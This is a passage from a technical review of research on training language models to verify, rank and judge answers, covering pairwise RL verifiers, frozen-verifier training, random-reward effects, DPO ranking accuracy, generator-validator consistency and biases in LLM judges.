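V1-PairRL scored about six points higher on CodeContests at the first attempt than a version trained to score one program at a time. A possible reason is that a model scoring programs singly tends to approve too many. On one problem in the study, an untrained model gave full marks to 12 of 16 programs, although only four were correct. Comparing programs forces the model to look for differences. When Singh and colleagues took the programs for the comparisons from the model as it was before training, rather than from the model during training, the trained model became worse at picking its best program on all three benchmarks.

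V1-PairRL combines the two objectives in one training stage, the arrangement that did worst in the other two studies. Mixing the objectives therefore isn't harmful in itself. Singh and colleagues gave both tasks equal numbers of outputs and excluded the pairs that led to collapse, and either choice may have helped. They did not compare their method with an alternating schedule.

### A frozen verifier in the loop

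A model can also benefit from checking during training without learning to check. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) train a solver with a separate, frozen verifier. The solver attempts a problem, the verifier accepts the solution or explains what is wrong, and the solver revises it. The solver earns a reward if its final answer is correct.

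The verifier first needs its own training. Wu and Raghunathan give a copy of the model the reference solution, which makes errors much easier to find, and train the verifier to produce similar feedback without the reference. They train on text the verifier itself generates and add an RL reward for correct verdicts. With this verifier, Qwen3-8B solved 27.4% of a set of hard problems after 20 rounds of revision, compared with 20.6% with an untrained verifier. Plain SFT on feedback from the copy with the reference brought no gain.

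Training the solver with the frozen verifier also improved its first attempts, which it made before receiving any feedback. The solver started as a Qwen3-8B model that ordinary RL could no longer improve.

| Training of the solver | Hardest problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL until it stopped helping | 10.7% | 36.7% |
| Further RL with the frozen verifier | 14.7% | 47.7% |

The hardest problems are those that the original Qwen3-8B failed in all 32 attempts, and the hard problems are those it solved less than 20% of the time. Continuing ordinary RL for the same number of extra steps brought no improvement.

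GRPO's formula suggests why feedback could help here. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. If feedback raises the success rate to 10%, 57% of groups contain a success. The model then has more successes to learn from, and some of what it learns carries over to its first attempt.

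Most of that benefit didn't require a skilled verifier. Averaged over both sets of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the solver criticised its own work during training. The trained verifier made more difference when both models could revise their answers for 20 rounds. Accuracy then reached 43.3% with it and 39.4% with self-criticism.

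Wu and Raghunathan rewarded their solver only for solutions, whereas Chen and colleagues rewarded their model only for verdicts and found that it became better at solving. Wu and Raghunathan's verifier affects the solver indirectly, by changing the text the solver receives as input during training.

### Would random rewards have done the same?

Qwen models can improve in mathematics even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The first version of the paper also reported gains of 13.8 points from rewarding only the format and 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers. If almost any reward helps a Qwen model, then its improvement after being rewarded for correct verdicts may have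 little to do with the judging task.

Random rewards should have no effect on average, since they push each answer up as often as down. One explanation for why they do have an effect is that clipping upsets this balance. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, but can fall only to 0.72. A token with probability 0.02 reaches the limit in both directions. The net effect favours whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions in the style of Python code, and *Spurious Rewards* reports that these solutions are more often correct, so using this style more often raises its score. Chen et al. and Singh et al. both use a higher upper limit, which should weaken this bias but may not remove it.

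A second explanation is that Qwen was trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to a review in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). The gains from random rewards also largely disappear on AIME 2025. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes contamination in its own experiments, because the datasets used for training there aren't among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses contamination of the training problems, but not of MATH-500. A third explanation is that any sufficiently strong model can benefit from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

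Testing another model family helps but isn't conclusive. Shao and colleagues found little or no improvement in Llama and OLMo models, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training as a way to bring out abilities a model already has, and studies it mainly in OLMo-2. In one experiment, the prompts were random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction made a large difference, even though coin tosses decided the rewards in both cases. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

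| Study | Models trained | Relevant control | Control still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | RL on solving | Random verdict labels; another family |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, MiMo-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision | Reward for format alone, on Qwen only | Random preference labels |
| Singh and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | RL on writing, with as many outputs in total | Random verdict labels; another family |
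| Wu and Raghunathan | Qwen3-8B | Longer ordinary RL | Uninformative feedback during training; another family |

The self-verification study is the most open to the objection that training only brought out abilities the models already had. It found that training on checking matched training on solving, which is what would happen if both had only that effect. The lower scores on AIME 2025 strengthen the objection. However, Chen and colleagues used chat models, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen base models but only maintained that of Qwen's chat models. Random rewards would also be unlikely to raise judgment accuracy by 17 points, as happened at 1.5B, so the models did learn to check. It is less certain that learning to check is what improved their solutions.

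Improvements that RL produces regardless of the reward are less of a concern for V1-PairRL and training with a frozen verifier. Their baselines are the same Qwen models after RL with correct rewards, so the baselines should show those improvements too. Such improvements can't easily explain why V1-PairRL did better with half as much practice at writing, or why a solver that ordinary RL could no longer improve got better once it received feedback.

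Only Wang and colleagues include other model families. Training on the same comparisons improved two versions of Xiaomi's MiMo-VL by 1.3 and 1.7 points, although these averages include the judging benchmarks. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision improved from 47.2 to 48.4 on 20 benchmarks that score its own answers. More than half of that gain came from MathVision, which tests mathematics, and MMMU, which tests college-level subjects. The researchers didn't repeat the format-only control on Llama, so a better habit of reasoning could explain much of this small gain.

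None of the four studies reports a run with shuffled verdict labels, which would be the most direct test. *VeriThinker* reports such a run for supervised correctness checks, and the benefit disappeared when the labels were random.

### How far the results apply to SFT and human preferences

All of these runs start from instruction-trained models, and none adds a judgment task to an SFT loss. They show that judgment data can improve answers when the model reasons first and is rewarded for its verdict, but they give little reason to expect the same from SFT on verdicts. In the image study, SFT on the same comparisons failed to improve answers, and *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* also attributed its improvement in written solutions to RL. A developer with spare comparison data may benefit more from using it in an RL stage after SFT than from adding it to the SFT examples.

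The results are harder to apply to human preferences, because a preference label is less clear-cut than a program's check of an answer. The reward measures only agreement with the label, so it also reinforces reasoning that shares the annotators' biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and the model may carry those biases into its own writing.

The image study is the only one of the four that trained on preferences, and its gains make it plausible that checkable labels aren't essential. But many of its comparisons depend on whether an answer matches the image, which is closer to correctness than to taste. Its benchmarks are also mostly questions with fixed answers, and Wang and colleagues did not ask people whether they preferred the trained model's replies. Improving at reading charts and solving geometry problems is weak evidence that the same training would produce better advice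 about cleaning products.

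## Does the model come to understand what makes an answer better?

A model that gets better at ranking or judging answers may have learned what makes them good, or only which features good answers tend to share. "Understanding" is too vague to measure, but it implies four claims that researchers can test. On the bleach question, they would mean:

- Ranking: the model scores the chlorine warning above the falsehood, even if neither was in its training data.
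- Agreement: a model that writes the warning also calls it correct when asked, and calls the falsehood incorrect.
- Transfer: a model trained to choose the better of two answers can also grade a single answer, or judge answers to a new kind of question.
- Independence from shortcuts: the verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places, or when someone pads the falsehood with extra sentences.

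A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a model that favoured any answer containing the word "poisonous" would rank the warning first, but would rank answers to tax questions no better than chance.

### Ranking unseen answers

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI developer Anthropic, made an early comparison of imitation and ranking, using models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Imitation used SFT on the better sample of each pair, and the resulting model ranked new samples by their mean log-probability per token. Preference modelling added an output that gave each sample a single score, and trained the model with the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models.

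Whether preference models ranked samples better than models trained by imitation depended on the kind of data. Preference models did much better on all three ranked datasets, where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, and their lead often grew with model size. The two methods did about equally well on the six binary datasets, where a sample is either right or wrong, like a program that passes or fails its tests. These covered code, word prediction and yes-or-no moral judgments.

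Askell and colleagues explain that a model trained by imitation on ranked data must either discard all but the best samples or imitate many mediocre ones. On the bleach question, the evasive answer B ranks above the false answer C, so a model that imitates the better answer in that pair learns to be evasive. A preference model can learn that B is better than C without treating B as a good answer.

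The paper acknowledges that the line between the two kinds is blurry, because code that passes its tests can still be written well or badly. Imitation also did unusually well on code, since the models had already seen a lot of Python. The experiments still support the claim that a model trained to score answers can rank answers it hasn't seen, but they don't show that a model trained to write answers can rank them through the probabilities it assigns.

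Later evidence mostly suggests that those probabilities do not reliably favor the preferred answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured the ranking accuracy of released chat models and found it was below 60% on most of the common preference datasets. The table gives results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records what share of raters preferred each answer.

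| Model | Ranking accuracy, per token | Ideal, per token | Ranking accuracy, whole answer | Ideal, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The ideal figures are medians over several values of DPO's parameter β, and describe a model that optimises the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly. If a share α of raters prefers y_w, the perfectly trained model P* satisfies

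log [P*(y_w | x) / P*(y_l | x)] = log [P_ref(y_w | x) / P_ref(y_l | x)] + (1/β)·log [α / (1 - α)]

Suppose the worse answer starts 10 units of log-probability ahead, 80% of raters prefer the other one, and β is 0.1. Perfect training then shifts the gap by 13.9 units toward the better answer, enough to reverse the order. With β = 1 the shift is only 1.4 units, so even perfect training would leave the worse answer ahead.

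Real training stops well short of this optimum. DPO's loss on the pair starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, halving the worse answer's lead from 10 to 5 lowers the loss to 0.47, but the worse answer still ranks first. Chen and colleagues prove that the order becomes correct only when the loss falls to -log σ(βc), where c is the worse answer's initial lead. This threshold is 0.31 for a lead of 10 and 0.007 for a lead of 50, which is possible with long answers.

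They then trained three models on HH-RLHF and tracked individual training pairs. When Pythia 2.8B reached its lowest loss on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had first ranked wrongly. Most of the drop in loss came from widening the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly. The pairs hardest to correct had longer answers.

These models may have learned something about quality despite their low ranking accuracy. Preferred answers tend to be longer, which probably explains the whole-answer figures below 50%. Even per token, probability depends on how common the wording is. DPO measures preference by how much each answer's probability changes relative to the starting model, so a model can learn a preference in this sense and still assign the rejected answer a higher probability. Chen and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that the model generates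 text by sampling from its probabilities, not from those changes.

Higher ranking accuracy does not always mean better writing. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's parameters moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out data was still improving. In the mathematics experiments with unconstrained ranking losses, ranking accuracy and answer quality diverged more sharply. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing the answers a model writes.

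### Agreement between writing and judging

A model can write a correct answer and then reject it. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Generator-validator consistency measures how often a model's answer agrees with its later check of that answer.

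The simplest test is to ask the model whether its own answer is correct and count each "yes". A model that always says "yes" would get a perfect score, so Li and colleagues add randomness. For some tasks, they randomly request a correct or deliberately incorrect answer. If the model writes the falsehood about bleach on request, the consistent verdict is "False". For other tasks, the model chooses between two texts in random order, and the consistent choice is the one it wrote to fit the request. Guessing gives a score of 50% in both versions.

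In June 2023, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time and Alpaca-30B 60%. GPT-4 scored 95% on factual questions but only 52% when it had to write in character despite a conflicting task, and then identify which character its text fitted. These models are old, so the figures matter less than the method for improving them, which needs no labelled data:

1. The model answers a set of questions, with the randomness just described.
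2. The same model checks each answer.
3. A filter keeps only the examples in which the answer and the verdict agree.
4. The original model trains on both the answers and the verdicts that remain.
5. The trained model produces new data for the next round.

The loss in step 4 is

L = -log P_θ(y_G | x_G) - log P_θ(y_V | x_V)

where x_G and y_G are the request and the answer, and x_V and y_V are the checking question and the verdict. This is SFT with an added judgment or verification task, except that the model supplies all the targets. The table shows the effect on Alpaca-30B.

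| Task | Consistency, before and after three rounds | Answer score before, after one round and after three | Checking accuracy, before and after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 62.9% → 96.5% | 66.8%, 71.5%, 72.7% | 74.3% → 82.9% |
| Changing one number in an equation to reach a target | 71.2% → 97.0% | 44.1%, 63.1%, 47.5% | 97.0% → 96.3% |
| Staying in character despite a conflicting task | 49.0% → 98.0% | 41.8%, 77.7%, 83.7% | 81.7% → 99.6% |
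| Factual questions | 79.9% → 96.4% | 66.3%, 67.1%, 67.5% | 65.4% → 69.6% |
| Rewriting in a given style | 75.9% → 93.9% | 89.2%, 92.2%, 88.4% | 75.4% → 85.3% |
| Harmless replies to harmful questions | 51.6% → 82.8% | 75.4%, 86.6%, 83.7% | 85.7% → 96.7% |

Training on the filtered data raised average consistency from 65.1% to 94.1%. Training on the same kind of data without the filter left it at 63.4%, so practice at both tasks is not enough to produce agreement.

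But a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. On the equation task, consistency rose from 82% to 97% between the first and third rounds, while accuracy fell from 63% back to 48%. The smaller Alpaca-7B became more consistent at rewriting text in a given style, but its rewrites got slightly worse. A model can consistently rate its own wrong answers as correct, so consistency is evidence of understanding only if accuracy rises too.

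The gains in consistency extended beyond the training tasks. Consistency rose from 71% to 86% on a different set of factual questions, from 66% to 87% on new writing styles, and from 75% to 90% on new categories of harmful question. For harmful questions, the improvement in the replies themselves, which GPT-4 graded, matters more than consistency. With the loss as written, the training data also includes harmful replies to prompts that asked for them, which a developer would probably want to leave out.

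Li and colleagues attribute the better answers to the filter. On factual questions, the answers it kept were correct about 10 points more often than those it removed. If so, the improvement is an indirect effect of judging, because the verdicts determine the training data. Practice at checking may also have helped directly, but neither of their comparison methods trains on the filtered answers without the verdicts, so the two effects can't be separated. Training can produce the claimed agreement, but a developer can't assume it.

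### Does skill at answering carry over to judging?

Stronger models usually judge better, but this could be because they are better at everything. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested whether judging relies on the knowledge used in answering. If it does, a model should judge best on the questions it can answer itself. They had 11 models answer questions and then judge other models' answers to the same questions.

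A model's success at judging answers may not show that it understands what makes one better, though at first it seems to. The judges accepted answers too readily, calling 11 to 22 percentage points more of them correct than were. On an easy question, the judge and the other model usually both answer correctly, so accepting the other model's answer is usually the right verdict. The judge can therefore do well at both answering and judging without using its own knowledge of the answer when it judges.

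To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. G records whether the judge answered the question correctly, J whether its verdict was correct, and A whether the answer being judged was correct. With r for the ordinary correlation between two of these,

r_GJ|A = (r_GJ - r_GA·r_JA) / √[(1 - r_GA²)(1 - r_JA²)]

For example, if r_GJ and r_GA are both 0.4 and r_JA is 0.6, the partial correlation is only 0.22.

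They report 33 of these figures, for 11 judges on three datasets. Twenty-five were below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5. Part of the weakness may be statistical, because the judges solved nearly all the school mathematics problems in one dataset, which leaves little variation to correlate. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the values were also low, from 0.13 to 0.29. Llama 3.1 405B was only about 60% accurate there when judging wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly.

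Showing the judge its own earlier answer raised the correlations by about 0.35 on average, bringing 22 of the 33 above 0.5. This brings the model's question-answering ability into its judgments, but it also turns judging partly into checking whether two answers match, so some of the increase follows from the method itself. A judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct one. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly.

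These correlations across finished models don't rule out that training on one skill improves the other, as reinforcement learning on verification improved problem-solving.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) comes closer to a training experiment. It starts from one fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B and applies reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding, science, instruction-following or tool use. Other versions combine all five areas, either by training on them together or by merging specialised models. Each model then checks its own attempts, seeing only the final answer in outcome checking and the full reasoning in process checking. Across the models, answering scores correlated positively with outcome-checking scores (+0.63) and negatively with process-checking scores (-0.53).

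The opposite signs suggest that practice at solving makes models better at recognising right answers but worse at following an argument. However, the paper lists only nine models, and two of them largely account for the negative correlation. The model trained on all five areas answered well, but its process-checking score fell from 83.3 after SFT alone to 58.1. The model trained on tool use answered less well than most but had the highest process-checking score, 91.1. Recalculating from the published averages gives a correlation of about -0.5 for all nine models, about -0.35 without the model trained on all five areas, and about -0.16 with both models removed.

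The positive correlation has a different weakness. As with the verifiers in *VeriThinker*, a checker that accepts every attempt scores higher when the model answers better, because more of the attempts it accepts are correct. If the judge score is plain accuracy, the SFT model beats this baseline by 13 points at outcome checking, and the jointly trained model by only one.

The fall in process checking is still a warning that training can improve a model's answers and damage its ability to check them. The fall was largest in instruction-following, where the jointly trained model scored 27.5, down from 72.3 after SFT. The reasoning in these tasks often includes a plan, such as writing exactly three bullet points, and a checker may accept the plan without noticing that the answer has four.

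### From comparing pairs to judging single answers

Training a model to compare answers can make it better at judging single answers, but only when the pairs are closely matched to the task. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether a single answer meets a criterion, such as being free of invented facts. For each training answer, another model wrote a second answer to the same question that should receive the opposite verdict. The second answer was meant to differ only in what the criterion covers and to keep the same length, topic and style. DeepSeek-R1 checked each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept a pair only if both verdicts matched the intended one.

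Single answers to different questions vary in many ways at once, so you can't tell from their labels which difference matters. The chlorine warning would pair well with a false answer such as "Yes. The two react but release only steam, which is harmless." The two answers have nearly the same form, so a judge has to learn from the content.

The table shows macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives both verdicts equal weight. It is an average over six criteria, with a separately trained judge for each.

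| Training | Score on single answers |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Separate judges for each format, merged afterwards | 86.6 |
| Single answers and pairs together | 90.4 |

Adding pairs improved the average by 2.5 points and helped on every criterion, although the gain on leaks of unsafe content was within the variation between test runs. Training on pairs alone hardly helped, which is clear evidence that practice at choosing the answer that meets a criterion does not easily make a judge better at saying whether a single answer meets it.

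An earlier judge, Prometheus 2, had done better when its developers trained two separate models and merged them. Zangooei and colleagues explain the difference through the shape of the two losses. Joint training minimises w·L_single + (1 - w)·L_pair, where w is the share of single-answer examples. Near the optimum, along one direction in the space of parameters, the solution is approximately

θ = [w·h_s·θ_s + (1 - w)·h_p·θ_p] / [w·h_s + (1 - w)·h_p]

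Here θ_s and θ_p are the best values for single answers and for pairs, and h_s and h_p measure how steeply each loss rises away from its best value. Suppose θ_s = 0, θ_p = 1, h_s = 1 and w = 0.5. Joint training then moves to 0.09 if the pair loss is nearly flat (h_p = 0.1) and to 0.91 if it is steep (h_p = 10). Merging the two models equally gives 0.5 in both cases.

Joint training can therefore learn from the pairs when they are informative and otherwise stay close to the best single-answer judge. Zangooei and colleagues conjecture that matched pairs make this possible, whereas Prometheus 2 took its pairs from a separate dataset. Their results fit this conjecture, but their main comparison doesn't include a judge trained on the new answers one at a time. Some of the gain may therefore come from having closely matched answers rather than from comparing them, as in the experiments with slightly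 altered instructions.

Askell and colleagues found a more general kind of transfer. They trained preference models on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on small datasets of summaries or moral judgments. The first stage reduced the amount of new data needed, especially in larger models. It worked best when they turned each ranked pair into two separate good-or-bad examples. They suspect that a model often has to unlearn the ranking from one source before it can learn another. The first stage seems to make a new standard of quality easier to learn, but the model still needs examples of that standard.

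### Length, order and the wording of the question

Ordinary post-training can make a judge more sensitive to features unrelated to quality. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through SFT and DPO, and OLMo-2 through a final stage of reinforcement learning. At every stage, each model wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. None of the models was trained specifically to judge, so the study shows how imitation and preference training affect judgment as a side effect.

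The table compares the first and last stages. Its middle columns, calculated from the published estimates, show how much a story's chance of being chosen changes if it is twice as long as its rival, with predictability held fixed.

| Judge | Effect of double length, asked which is "more creative" | Effect of double length, asked which is "better" | Average change when the stories swap places, asked which is "more creative" |
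|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 0 points | -5 points | 15 points |
| OLMo-2, final | +7 points | -11 points | 37 points |
| Zephyr, base | +8 points | +5 points | 15 points |
| Zephyr, final | +14 points | +12 points | 21 points |

Length mattered more after training in every case, but not always in the same direction. When asked which story was better, OLMo-2 increasingly favoured the shorter one, so a fixed penalty on long answers would make it a worse judge. The effect of order didn't rise at every stage, and in Zephyr it was slightly lower after SFT than before. The study used only ten writing prompts, and it cut off the longest stories mid-sentence, which may have distorted the estimates for length.

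Changing one word in the question worsened the judgments more than either bias did. As a check, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words were shuffled. When asked which text was better, every judge chose the intact story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, both base models still chose the intact story, but every trained judge failed. The Zephyr model after SFT chose the shuffled text 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual".

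Training also changed how the models wrote much more than how they judged writing. OLMo-2's stories became 7% to 9% more predictable and Zephyr's about 24%, as measured by a model from the other family. When the trained models judged which story was better, none showed an estimated increase of even one point in its preference for predictable writing, although the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the most different pairs. This is further evidence that a model's writing and its judgment can develop separately.

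These models' verdicts therefore do rely on shortcuts. Training on both orders of each pair and on pairs matched for length can reduce this reliance, but a developer has to test for it with each question the judge will be asked.

The judges also failed a test unrelated to length or order. When one of two intact stories had been written for a different prompt, they chose the story that fitted the prompt in only 50% to 70% of cases, even when asked which was better. *RRM* addresses this weakness directly by including comparisons with answers borrowed from other prompts.
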